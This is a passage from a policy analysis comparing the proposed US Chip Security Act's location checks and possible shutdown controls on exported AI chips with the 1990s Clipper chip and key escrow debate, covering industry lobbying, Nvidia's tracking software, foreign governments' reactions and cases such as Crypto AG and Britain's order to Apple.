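Critics who expect location checks to lead to off switches can point to Representative Bill Foster. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (5 May 2025) describes his plan for two sets of rules, one to track exported chips and one to stop chips from starting up if they are not properly licensed under export controls. Foster accepted that the second would be technically harder, but thought it was time to discuss with manufacturers how to do it.

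Foster's proposed boot check would have worked as an operating licence. The bills introduced later that month only ordered a study of ways to alter smuggled chips, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy took those ways to include slowing the chips down. Newsroom America reports that Foster now co-sponsors the Act.

As in the FBI documents, a supporter of the first control had a stronger one in mind. But Foster announced the plan to a news agency, so opponents could fight it before Congress voted, and later drafts dropped the study. The FBI's view became public more than two years after the bureau wrote it down, and only because a campaign group had asked for the documents. Foster's plan shows that at least one sponsor has wanted to stop chips remotely, but it doesn't show that the government has a hidden programme to do so.

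### Companies, tenants and researchers

Clipper would have given the police access to private conversations, which American law protects strongly. Most AI chips belong to companies, many of which already need a government licence to receive them. Telling BIS that a chip is in a Malaysian data centre reveals little about anybody's private life. A company has legitimate trade secrets, but it can't reasonably expect to hide an export-controlled product's location from the agency that licensed it.

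The people who use the chips often don't own them. A cloud company may rent the same chips to a start-up, a university and a newspaper in one week. Unlike a timing check, a customer list identifies these tenants. The Act's record might also identify them, but this is unclear because the text does not define "end-user", which could mean the company that runs the data centre or everyone who rents from it. The first study that the 2026 text orders also covers mechanisms to detect whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip. Such a mechanism would need some information about who is using the chip to tell a forbidden tenant from a permitted one.

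Shutting off chips could affect the customers who rent them, even if nobody collected information about those customers. Suppose a cloud company rents 8,000 chips to 200 customers, and the authorities refuse to renew its operating licences because they suspect it of serving one forbidden client. The other 199 customers, who did nothing wrong, would also lose their service and might not learn why. A large developer could probably move its work elsewhere, but a doctoral student might lose an experiment and have no money to repeat it.

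If chip controls kept detailed records of computation, the interests at stake would be closer to those in the Clipper debate. A researcher testing a government's AI system for flaws, for example, may not want that government to know what the tests are or when they run. The rights at stake are narrower than in the encryption debate if the controls report only on the machine, but they widen as the controls report more about its users and their work.

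### Limits that could hold

The 2026 text makes it harder to use the courts to check officials. It applies a section of the export-control law that exempts decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. An owner could still claim that the government had violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers. The bill partly makes up for the exemption by requiring the Secretary to publish proposed regulations and invite comments.

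Operating licences would need a special rule, because the authorities can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. Congress could make renewal automatic unless a judge approved a refusal. With the 30-day licences in the earlier example, no chip would stop for the first 10 days. A judge could hear the owner in that time without letting any suspect chip run longer than it otherwise would. Tenants could ask for time to move their work.

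Splitting authority works only if the people who share it can refuse to cooperate. Clipper's escrow agents were separate offices, but both answered to the same president. If a chip accepts new rules with any three of five signatures, and three of the signers answer to one government, that government can change the rules alone. A stronger arrangement would include signers the government can't dismiss, such as an independent auditor or the chip's owner.

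Publishing a chip's design lets outsiders look for hidden functions, but they also need to know that the chip is running the published version. A public log could help. The manufacturer would list a hash of every firmware version it signed, in a form nobody could alter without leaving evidence, and chips would run only the listed versions. A court could still order Nvidia to sign special firmware for one customer, but everyone could see the new entry. Apple introduced a similar log in 2024 for the servers behind its cloud AI features, and its devices send data only to servers whose software is listed. A log shows only that a version exists, so reviewers also need the code to find out what it does.

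Auditors can catch misuse that a public log of firmware would miss, such as an official looking up a competitor's chips for a friend. To do so, they need a record of every query and access that does not depend on the agency's goodwill. In 2007, on orders from Congress, the Justice Department's inspector general examined 77 FBI investigation files for misuse of national security letters, which demand customer records from companies without a judge's approval. In 17 of the files, the inspector general found possible violations that the FBI had not reported.

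An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the whole system. Lawmakers often renew surveillance powers with little change, but Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators demand business records, lapsed in March 2020 after several extensions. The 2026 text of the Chip Security Act has no expiry date. It requires yearly reports to Congress on further mechanisms, starting within two years and continuing for three more. The reports would therefore end after about five years, but the Secretary's power to keep the location record would continue.

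The Act also makes it easier to tighten the controls than to relax them. The Secretary must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis before waiving a requirement, but to add a mechanism only has to identify it in one of the reports, which may have a classified annex. Congress could require the same notice in both cases and require that the description of any new mechanism be public.

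## Do manufacturers and buyers accept it?

Nobody had to build or buy the Clipper chip, but the Chip Security Act would bar manufacturers from exporting advanced AI chips without an approved mechanism. Manufacturers could still lobby against the law or do the minimum it requires. Their customers could switch suppliers only if another supplier had chips to sell.

### A telephone with one large customer

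AT&T's Clipper device cost more than $1,000, and a secure call needed one at each end. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of them, and no private customer bought nearly as many. Officials had hoped that government orders would bring down the price and that anyone who dealt with federal agencies would want a compatible device. But most companies wanted to protect calls between their own offices, which they could do with any matching pair of scramblers. In a *Time*/CNN poll in March 1994, 80 per cent of respondents opposed Clipper after hearing what it was.

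Software companies had a broader complaint. The export rules allowed only weak encryption, so a company that wanted to sell strong encryption at home and also sell abroad had to make two versions of its product. As Jarvis and Martin explain, many made only the weak version and sold it everywhere. Key escrow would have let them export something stronger, but they expected foreign customers to refuse a product whose keys were held by the American government. In June 1993 a trade association of more than a thousand software publishers counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, whose 56-bit keys were longer than the American export rules ordinarily allowed.

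Microsoft led the lobbying, mostly through trade associations, according to Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel. One ally was Jim Bidzos, whose company, RSA Data Security, licensed encryption technology to much of the industry. Bidzos and Bill Gates spent a day planning how to overturn the rules, and Gates pointed Bidzos to lobbyists with access to President Clinton's circle.

### Stronger exports in return for a promise

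The White House announced the change from key escrow to key recovery on 12 July 1996, and in October Gore offered companies relief from export limits. They could normally export only 40-bit encryption, but the offer let them export 56-bit encryption, which has 65,536 times as many possible keys. Each licence lasted six months, and a company could lose it if it made no progress towards key recovery. After two years, anything stronger than 40 bits would need key recovery to qualify for export.

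Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed a Key Recovery Alliance that month. It grew to more than fifty members, and Gore's office announced "a critical mass of companies willing to work with us". But Bidzos, whose company was a founding member, wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government "the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". Bidzos later said that some members had wanted to help and others just hadn't wanted to refuse.

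The terms encouraged that attitude because a company could start selling 56-bit products immediately, while the key recovery it had promised was up to two years away. It gained nothing by refusing, and it could decide later that its customers didn't want key recovery.

Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that officials marketed key recovery to those customers as something everybody would want, because people lose their keys. This was a fair point about stored files, since a company could otherwise lose its accounts when an employee forgot a password. But, as Abelson and colleagues objected in 1997, nobody needs to recover the key to a telephone call, because the callers can ring again. The police wanted keys to calls and messages as well as files, but customers had a use for only some of them.

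The reward also lost its value. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. Two months later the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit exports.

The rules of January 2000 went much further. They allowed the export of products with keys of any length, with or without key recovery, usually after one technical review. Companies could sell mass-market products even to most foreign governments, and programmers could publish free encryption code online after notifying the authorities. The government still reviewed most commercial products, so it knew what American companies were selling. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Jarvis and Martin that this knowledge had been part of the argument for giving way. If foreigners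 were going to buy encryption anyway, he said, it was better that they bought American products than Israeli or Russian ones "that we didn't know anything about".

### Four explanations for the failure

Jarvis, an independent researcher, and Martin, a professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, investigated why the government dropped key escrow, which they date to late 1997. They approached 55 people and interviewed eleven, including officials, lobbyists, campaigners and cryptographers. They conclude that industry's objections were decisive.

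McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Dorothy Denning, who had publicly supported Clipper, gave industry perhaps the largest role. Reinsch saw no single cause but said everybody understood that the policy wouldn't work "if the companies didn't want to make it work". These people were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and lobbyists have a motive to exaggerate their success. The officials on the losing side had no such motive, so their agreement counts for more. The one dissenter, Richard George of the NSA, credited court rulings against the export rules and public anger about privacy. McConnell replied, in effect, that the policy papers sent to the president never mentioned the court cases.

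Jarvis and Martin point out that Blaze published his work on technical flaws in 1994, but the policy continued for another three years. None of their interviewees thought his work had been decisive. This is good evidence that it did not end key escrow as a policy, but weaker evidence that it did not end Clipper, because by 1996 the government had moved on to key recovery and no longer needed the chip. Technical criticism may have mattered more in 1997, when Abelson and colleagues published a report coordinated by Jim Dempsey's organisation. Dempsey thinks the report stopped officials from telling the public to trust their expertise.

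An earlier study, published in 2003, argued that the White House gave up because Congress would otherwise have killed the policy. The interviewees gave this explanation little weight. Members introduced bills to tighten the rules and bills to loosen them, but none became law. That deadlock had an important effect that is easy to miss in the interviews. Without a law requiring key recovery, the government depended on companies to volunteer, so their objections carried great weight.

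Foreign refusal is hard to separate from industry's case against key escrow, since the companies' main argument was that foreigners wouldn't buy. Baker says "nobody looked too closely" at whether this was true. He thought a company selling in Turkey might have stored the keys there, under the control of Turkish courts. But when international bodies declined to endorse key escrow in 1997, the industry's prediction became very hard to dispute. The two explanations are probably best treated as one, in which American companies applied the pressure and foreign governments gave them the reason for it.

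Buyers of AT&T's telephone paid for a feature that was useful only to the police, which is enough on its own to explain why the phone sold so badly.

### From a Senate bill to the defence bill

The Chip Security Act has had a much easier time in Congress than bills from either side of the encryption debate did. Huizenga introduced the House version on 15 May 2025, a week after Cotton introduced his in the Senate. The House text from August (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) still required a mechanism "that permits location verification" on every covered chip before export.

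In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected that the tracking was untested. Prosecutors had just charged a co-founder of Super Micro with smuggling Nvidia chips, which gave the bill "new urgency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March, a week after the indictment. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but the bill's record gives a count of 42 to 0.

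The industry lost the vote but won some of its arguments. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said that the bill had benefited from "industry feedback". By then the bill let the Commerce Department accept audits or attestations instead of location checks. Rehman assumes that pressure from the association also lengthened the deadlines, which is plausible, but gives no evidence.

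By July, members of Congress were moving to add the Act and two other measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. This greatly improved the Act's chances, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compared the two chambers' versions of the bill in October, after the full House had passed its own.

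Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. He gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time Scott had signalled support for the chip measures.

The defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), published the next day, describes two limits on sales. Total shipments of the chips in question to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount shipped to U.S. customers, and the Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern. RIA Novosti does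 not mention chip tracking. Congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the bill, but the details that follow come from Huizenga's June amendment, and the December bill may differ from it.

### Ways to comply, and by when

The June text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a chip security mechanism broadly enough to cover software, firmware, hardware and physical security. Its examples include:

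- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another body that the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable;
- timing checks by a landmark server.

Rehman counts about four options in the March version and notes that the Commerce Department, not the exporter, decides which to require. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might only have to attest that it still controls its chips, including their repair and disposal, while a Malaysian company nearby might have to accept timing checks.

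The table shows the deadlines if the June wording became law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which mechanisms the Secretary plans to propose | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with a mechanism required for exported chips | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First report on possible improvements | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
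| Any requirement to adopt those improvements | 2 years after the study is complete | End of 2030 |

Several clauses respond to the industry's objections. The first requirement can rely only on techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, so the department could not demand a technique that had not been invented by then. Under separate clauses, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require kill switches or location checks that involve physical changes to hardware.

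Another clause addresses the fear that defeated key escrow, that customers would buy foreign products instead. In 1993 software publishers had to count their foreign competitors themselves. Under the June text, the Secretary would assess the competitiveness of foreign AI chips every year and could waive the Act's requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage. The waiver would be hard to get, because the Secretary would also have to find that the mechanisms were inconsistent with national security and that existing export powers had failed to deal with the competition.

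The Act also reverses the order of Gore's bargain. In 1996, companies got export relief first and promised to add key recovery later. Under the Act, any relief would go only to chips that already have a mechanism, so chipmakers could not get relief and then put off the work. They would also have no guarantee of relief. The Secretary's first report, due before mechanisms become compulsory, would include any recommendations for more flexible export rules for chips with mechanisms, but a recommendation would not change the rules by itself.

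### Nvidia drops the word "optional"

When Reber wrote against kill switches in August 2025, he accepted optional software under the user's control. Nvidia announced such software, Fleet Intelligence, in December, but most customers seem not to have installed it. Nvidia says that it now monitors more than 100,000 chips. If the true figure is close to that, it is about 1.4 per cent of the 7 million chips from Nvidia's two latest generations that the company had shipped by October 2025. The low take-up doesn't prove that customers objected to the software, because those with their own monitoring tools may not have needed it. But with so few users, it would have missed most smuggling.

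On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software at "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to the announcement, as quoted by Martin, this will "help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Nvidia described the software as a secure way to verify the location and identity of customers' products for export compliance, whereas at launch it had emphasised inventory and chip health. Faisal adds that US government auditors could use the tracking too. Nvidia will also keep sending staff to customers' sites after delivery.

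The requirement is consistent with Reber's case against kill switches, since the software only reports. But at least for these customers, it departs from the principle that the customer should decide whether to use the software.

Political pressure probably explains the timing. Nvidia made the announcement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Scott's committee about smuggling and about sales to Megaspeed. In his opening statement, reproduced in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

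Nvidia's position on legislation had also shifted. In 2025 it lobbied successfully, with White House support, to keep another chip-export measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill. At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill and now claimed to support it. Huang did not recall saying so, according to Faisal. But in its November announcement, Nvidia said it trusted Congress to decide which chips could go to countries of concern, and it urged Congress to write the new BIS rule on remote access into law.

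Nvidia also has a commercial reason to move before the Act takes effect. If thousands of customers are already running Fleet Intelligence when the Commerce Department chooses mechanisms, Nvidia can argue that the department should accept it. A timing check run by an independent operator would be harder for a chip's owner to fool, but Nvidia would have less control over it.

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia never doubted that tracking was possible and that its representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster acknowledged that the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster wants the bill to pass, so he is not a neutral witness. But his claim fits the successful H100 prototype,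 and Nvidia's later decision to require its own tracking software makes it easier to believe.

Even if Foster is right, the industry association may not have been dishonest. Nvidia's engineers may have meant only that a chip can answer a timing request. The association was speaking for many companies and may have been thinking of how hard it is to run a reliable system in dozens of countries. Foster did not ask why Nvidia wasn't already using such tools voluntarily.

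Foster also told the magazine about plans for a stricter bill in the new year that would require operating licences, much like the boot check Foster proposed in 2025. Manufacturers who accept tracking to avoid stricter rules may therefore face licensing as well.

### Why buyers have less power this time

A cloud company that dislikes Fleet Intelligence has far fewer alternatives than a customer who disliked key recovery had in 1997, when more than 800 encryption products were available. Huawei makes few chips, and the Act would also apply to AMD and other American designers of AI chips. Nvidia's chips are scarce enough that it can set terms, such as its reported demand for customer lists.

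International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner in Illinois that sells servers, opened a regional base in Malaysia and now faces the new licence requirement there. Its head of sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that the rules were "another hurdle" and risked "vilifying an entire region". Asked about Fleet Intelligence, he said that if promising to use it helped customers get approval, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". This is one company's opinion, but it shows that a buyer can dislike a control and still accept it.

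The biggest buyers have little reason to oppose chip tracking. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power would benefit from the exemption for chips in the United States, and they could probably use attestations for their chips elsewhere. The burden would fall mainly on smaller foreign companies, which have little influence in Congress. Key recovery, by contrast, would have affected Microsoft's products wherever it sold them, so the industry's richest lobbyist was also one of the companies with the most to lose.

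Baker told Jarvis and Martin that Silicon Valley and privacy campaigners usually win when they work together, and that the campaigners are much weaker alone. That alliance formed against key escrow because almost everybody makes phone calls and sends messages. Few people own a data-centre chip, and although groups that campaign on encryption have criticised the Act, they can't tell voters that the government will listen to their calls. Senators from both parties also now want to be seen stopping smuggling.

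Customers may also have some use for tracking. A company with 50,000 chips needs to know which are overheating and which have disappeared, and the Act requires the Secretary to study whether improved mechanisms would help companies manage their inventories. But officials also said key recovery would be useful to customers, and in both cases the customer's needs match the government's only in part. An honest owner wants accurate information about its chips and may be happy to keep it private, while the government needs that information from dishonest owners, who don't benefit from providing it.

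### A condition of sale

A RAND Corporation workshop discussed requiring chip buyers to accept such mechanisms as a condition of sale. Nvidia is now doing this with neoclouds. A seller can impose a condition much faster than Congress can pass a law, and can enforce it by withholding the next delivery. Clipper's sponsors never had this leverage. They could offer large orders and easier exports, but a company that refused could still sell whatever it liked in the United States.

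Withholding deliveries works best against a company that plans to buy again. A shell company will agree to install the software, then take the chips and disappear. The condition also binds only the first buyer unless the contract restricts resale and somebody checks. The condition would catch more smugglers if the seller refused large orders from unknown companies, which would require Nvidia to know its customers at least as well as it knows their chips' locations.

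Competition creates another problem. If Nvidia imposed strict conditions and AMD didn't, some customers would switch to AMD, and Nvidia would have an incentive to relax its terms. A law would set the same minimum for both. This is why it makes sense that Nvidia asked Congress to write the remote-access rule into law, since a company that must obey a rule wants to be sure its competitors must obey it too.

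The arrangement also depends on the chip shortage. A cloud company that installs Fleet Intelligence because it can't get chips otherwise hasn't come to trust it, and may remove it or switch suppliers when chips are plentiful. The Act's yearly assessment of foreign chips could give early warning of that, but only for sales already under threat.

### Who pays

The equipment for location checks would be cheap relative to the chips. The estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy puts a worldwide network of landmark servers at no more than $12.5 million a year. Suppose that a quarter of the 5.9 million chips Nvidia is making in 2026 go abroad:

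$12,500,000 ÷ 1,475,000 chips ≈ $8.50 per chip

That is about 0.02 per cent of the price of a $40,000 chip, so neither Nvidia nor its customers would have much reason to object.

If a $40,000 chip loses its value evenly over four years, each month it waits in a warehouse for approval costs its owner about $830, roughly a hundred times as much as the check. Rudometkin complained about this kind of cost, saying that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks were now "having to go through an entirely new layer of compliance".

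Small companies would pay the most per chip, because much of the work is the same however many chips they own. An employee paid $150,000 a year to handle the paperwork adds $150 a year per chip at a company with 1,000 chips and $1.50 at one with 100,000. Companies that rent out chips would probably pass part of the cost on to their customers.

The June text directs the Secretary to analyse the mechanisms' costs before choosing them and to recommend only cost-effective ones, but it does not specify who should pay. The US government bought most of the Clipper phones, so taxpayers bore much of the cost of that failure. If the Commerce Department chooses poor mechanisms for chips, manufacturers and their foreign customers will bear most of the cost.

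## Do other countries accept it?

The 2026 text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States, so it would track only chips in other governments' jurisdictions. Key escrow had a related problem in the 1990s. Encrypted messages cross borders, but the US government had no power to tell foreign governments where their citizens should store keys.

### Which government would hold the keys?

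Suppose a bank in Frankfurt sends an encrypted message to its New York office. If an American escrow agent holds the key, US officials can read the bank's messages, and the German police have to ask the US government for help. If a German agent holds it, the FBI has to ask the German government. If each country keeps a copy, thieves have two places to break into, and each government depends on the other's safeguards.

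German politicians complained openly about the first arrangement. In *The Truth about U.S. Encryption Policy* (1998), a speech to business leaders in Bonn, David Aaron, President Clinton's special envoy for cryptography, denied their claims that Germans had to deposit their keys in the United States and that key recovery was a back door for American intelligence. Customers could choose an agent abroad or keep their own recovery keys, and Washington had just stopped vetting foreign agents. That answered the complaint but made the policy less useful to American police, who would get keys held in Germany only if the German government approved.

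Two years earlier, the US government had hoped for much more. The *Transcript of a US Presentation given at a US/UK Government Meeting*, from late 1996 or early 1997, describes the goal as "a world in which key recovery encryption systems are the dominant form" of commercial encryption. Users would deposit a copy of their key with a private company, which could be foreign if both the US government and the company's own government accepted it. Governments would then agree to share keys or decrypted text. Covering every pair of the 29 countries then in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, would have required 406 separate agreements (29 × 28 ÷ 2), or one treaty that they all accepted.

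The presenters also admitted that their government could not make key recovery compulsory at home, so they were asking other countries to promote a product that Americans could refuse.

In January 1997 Aaron reported on meetings with five governments and the European Commission. All of them supported lawful access in principle, and when negotiators at the OECD asked whether any government wanted to give it up, none did. But nearly all were unhappy that the United States had let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery, and many suspected it of seeking a commercial advantage. Aaron took the agreement on lawful access as a sign that key recovery would spread. It was weaker evidence than he thought, because a government can want access for its own police without wanting a system that also gives access to another country's police.

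### What the OECD and Wassenaar agreed

The American delegation wanted the OECD to endorse lawful access, partly to win over countries such as Japan. According to Jarvis and Martin, France supported key escrow, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil liberties grounds. Britain at first sided with the United States, but the Labour government elected in May 1997 was less willing to do so.

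The compromise, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (1997), says that national policies "may allow" lawful access, but that this does not imply that governments "should, or should not" pass laws to provide it. The guidelines also say that users should be free to choose their encryption, subject to the law, and that the market should drive the development of encryption.

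Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed, recalled that the OECD had explicitly rejected the American proposal. That may be a fair account of the negotiations, but the OECD's text is neutral on key recovery. This was still a defeat for the United States, which needed other countries to adopt key recovery and got only a statement that they could.

One clause in the guidelines distinguishes keys that keep data confidential from keys that only prove identity or integrity, and says that nobody should hand over the second kind without the owner's consent. An AI chip's attestation key is the second kind. A location check complies with this rule because the chip signs with its key without revealing it.

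The European Commission was less neutral. In its October 1997 policy paper, it aimed to guarantee the free movement of encryption products within the EU, which separate national escrow rules would have hindered. It also warned that people who feared monitoring might stay offline.

Washington tried again through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 33 countries coordinated their export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. In December 1998 the members dropped controls on encryption of up to 56 bits and set a 64-bit limit on previously unrestricted mass-market software. A Commerce Department statement in USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998) welcomed the new limit for closing "a significant loophole" and did not mention key recovery. But a German economics ministry press release, which Kuner (1998) translated in *German Government Declares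 Victory over US at Wassenaar*, said that "certain states" had sought special treatment for key recovery products and failed. In IT World Canada's *Groups condemn Wassenaar crypto pact*, a German export official said the same thing and named the United States.

Both governments had grounds to claim success. The other members would restrict what they sold to third countries, at least on paper, but would not favour products with built-in access. The restriction was weak because, as Shehadeh (1999) explained in *The Wassenaar Arrangement and Encryption Exports*, the arrangement is not binding and each member applies it through its own laws. Shehadeh advised Washington to abandon international key recovery.

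Export limits on AI chips resemble the part of encryption policy that other countries accepted. A location check differs from an ordinary export limit because it keeps working after the sale, inside another country. But unlike key recovery, it doesn't need a matching system in every country. A landmark server in Singapore can time replies from a chip in Malaysia without the Malaysian government's help, as long as Malaysia doesn't forbid data centres to answer.

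### Crypto AG

Foreign governments had more reason to distrust imported cipher equipment than most of them knew. Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company together for $5.75 million. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed this in February 2020, using the two agencies' internal histories.

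The company made secure machines for some friendly governments and weakened ones for most other customers. The weakened machines used algorithms that left subtle patterns in the output, rather than sending out the keys. Those patterns let American codebreakers do in seconds what might otherwise have taken months.

Suspicion did little to protect the customers. Argentina began to doubt its Crypto AG machines after the Falklands War of 1982, in which the United States had passed decoded Argentine messages to Britain. The company sent a mathematician to Buenos Aires to answer the Argentines' doubts. He said that the Americans had probably broken an older speech scrambler but that the main machine was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he did not know the machines were rigged. The Soviet Union and China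 never bought any.

In 1998, Aaron told the Germans that key recovery was not a back door for American intelligence. The CIA still owned Crypto AG at the time, and German intelligence had been the CIA's partner in the company until 1993. Nothing suggests that Aaron or the German politicians knew this. But foreign buyers who hear a similar assurance about AI chips can now point to a documented case in which a reputable company gave false assurances for decades.

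Because of Crypto AG, a government that reads the specification of a location check and finds it harmless may still worry about functions the specification leaves out, which limits what publishing it can achieve. The case is not evidence that Nvidia has done anything similar, and the technical parallel is loose, since a cipher machine exists to protect secrets and its weakness exposed them directly.

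Buyers also disliked a weakness that was public. In 1996 Lotus, whose Notes program many offices used for email, began exporting a version with 64-bit keys. For each message, the program encrypted 24 bits of the key so that the NSA could read them, and attached them to the message. The NSA then had to guess only 40 bits, while anyone else had to try nearly 17 million times as many possible keys. Lotus had announced the arrangement, but it caused a scandal in Sweden, where members of parliament and tax officials used Notes, when a newspaper reported it in 1997. The Swedes objected to the NSA's privileged position, which disclosure did not change.

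### Britain's order to Apple

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read data that customers stored in iCloud, its online storage service. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Companies that receive such a notice may not reveal it, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. The order conflicted with Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys on the customer's devices. Apple never holds those keys, so it can't open the data even in response to a lawful request, according to The Record.

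News of the order leaked in February, and Apple withdrew the feature in Britain rather than weaken it. British customers lost some protection, but the dispute was not settled, because the order also applied to users elsewhere. In August 2025, Computer Weekly reported on a tribunal document indicating that it covered iCloud users worldwide. The document is strong evidence of the order's scope but not an official account, because it set out "assumed facts" for the purposes of argument. Computer Weekly also reported that the order covered ordinary iCloud data as well as data protected by the withdrawn feature.

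The US government objected to a British order that reached Americans' data. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In the 1990s the US government had promoted a similar scheme, key recovery, to the British.

Britain then issued a second notice, which reportedly applies only to customers in the United Kingdom. In July 2026, Apple complained about it to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance cases. According to CyberInsider's *Apple challenges new UK demand to access encrypted iCloud data*, the complaint became public only because the tribunal had to notify Privacy International, which was already bringing its own case. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, attributes the narrower notice to Britain's defeat the year before.

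On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the British government had given Apple a technical capability notice. Officials had refused to confirm this for almost two years (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judges found that the government had not shown that confirmation would damage national security. They have not yet heard arguments on whether the notice is lawful. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027, and that customers outside Britain could still turn on the stronger protection in late November.

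Britain reduced diplomatic friction by limiting its order to people in its own territory, who can at least vote against the government that issued it. The Chip Security Act instead applies to chip owners abroad, which avoids a domestic quarrel but leaves those owners to rely on their own governments to object.

### China summons Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits, and it has about 15 per cent of the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic. The US government had blocked H20 sales in April and agreed to allow them again about two weeks before the summons.

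One reason the regulator gave was that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, which Cotton, Huizenga and Foster had all proposed that spring. The other was its claim that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. The regulator asked Nvidia for documents and published no technical evidence of its own.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Reber's post against kill switches came five days after the summons, which helps explain why it addressed remote disablement but not location checks.

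The regulator's second claim confused what a chip could do with what it does. The successful prototype suggests that Nvidia's chips can take part in a location check once somebody installs the software, so the experts were partly right about tracking. But nobody has publicly shown that an H20 contained a working tracker or off switch. Nvidia can't easily prove that the chip has neither, because a complete search would require giving its design and firmware to a government that wants to build competing chips.

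In August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the same regulator told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign ones.

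Beijing did accept some US chips. Washington decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, a much faster chip, and Reuters reported the following month that China had approved a first batch for import.

When Congress moved to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill in July 2026, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the United States to "stop politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. In the remarks Chow quotes, Liu discusses supply chains and the treatment of Chinese companies but does not mention backdoors.

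### Fear of backdoors or a wish for Chinese chips?

China has wanted to make its own advanced chips since long before anyone proposed a location check. Bloomberg reported in September 2024, eight months before Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, that officials were already discouraging companies from buying the H20 to help Chinese chipmakers. The November 2025 rule covered foreign chips whichever company made them. The *Financial Times* attributed the September order partly to regulators' finding that Chinese chips now matched the ones Nvidia was allowed to sell in China.

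The approval of the H200 supports the same conclusion. If officials had thought Nvidia's hardware was too dangerous to use, the H200, a faster chip from the same company, should have worried them at least as much as the H20. They seem to have been willing to take the risk for a chip that Chinese manufacturers could not match.

But the security concern may be sincere. Chinese officials were strictest about government work, where a backdoor would do the most harm. A state can also fear a future shutdown without believing that a kill switch exists today, and depending on American chips is riskier for China if Congress is discussing how to disable them. In that case, China's wish for its own chips is partly a response to the proposals.

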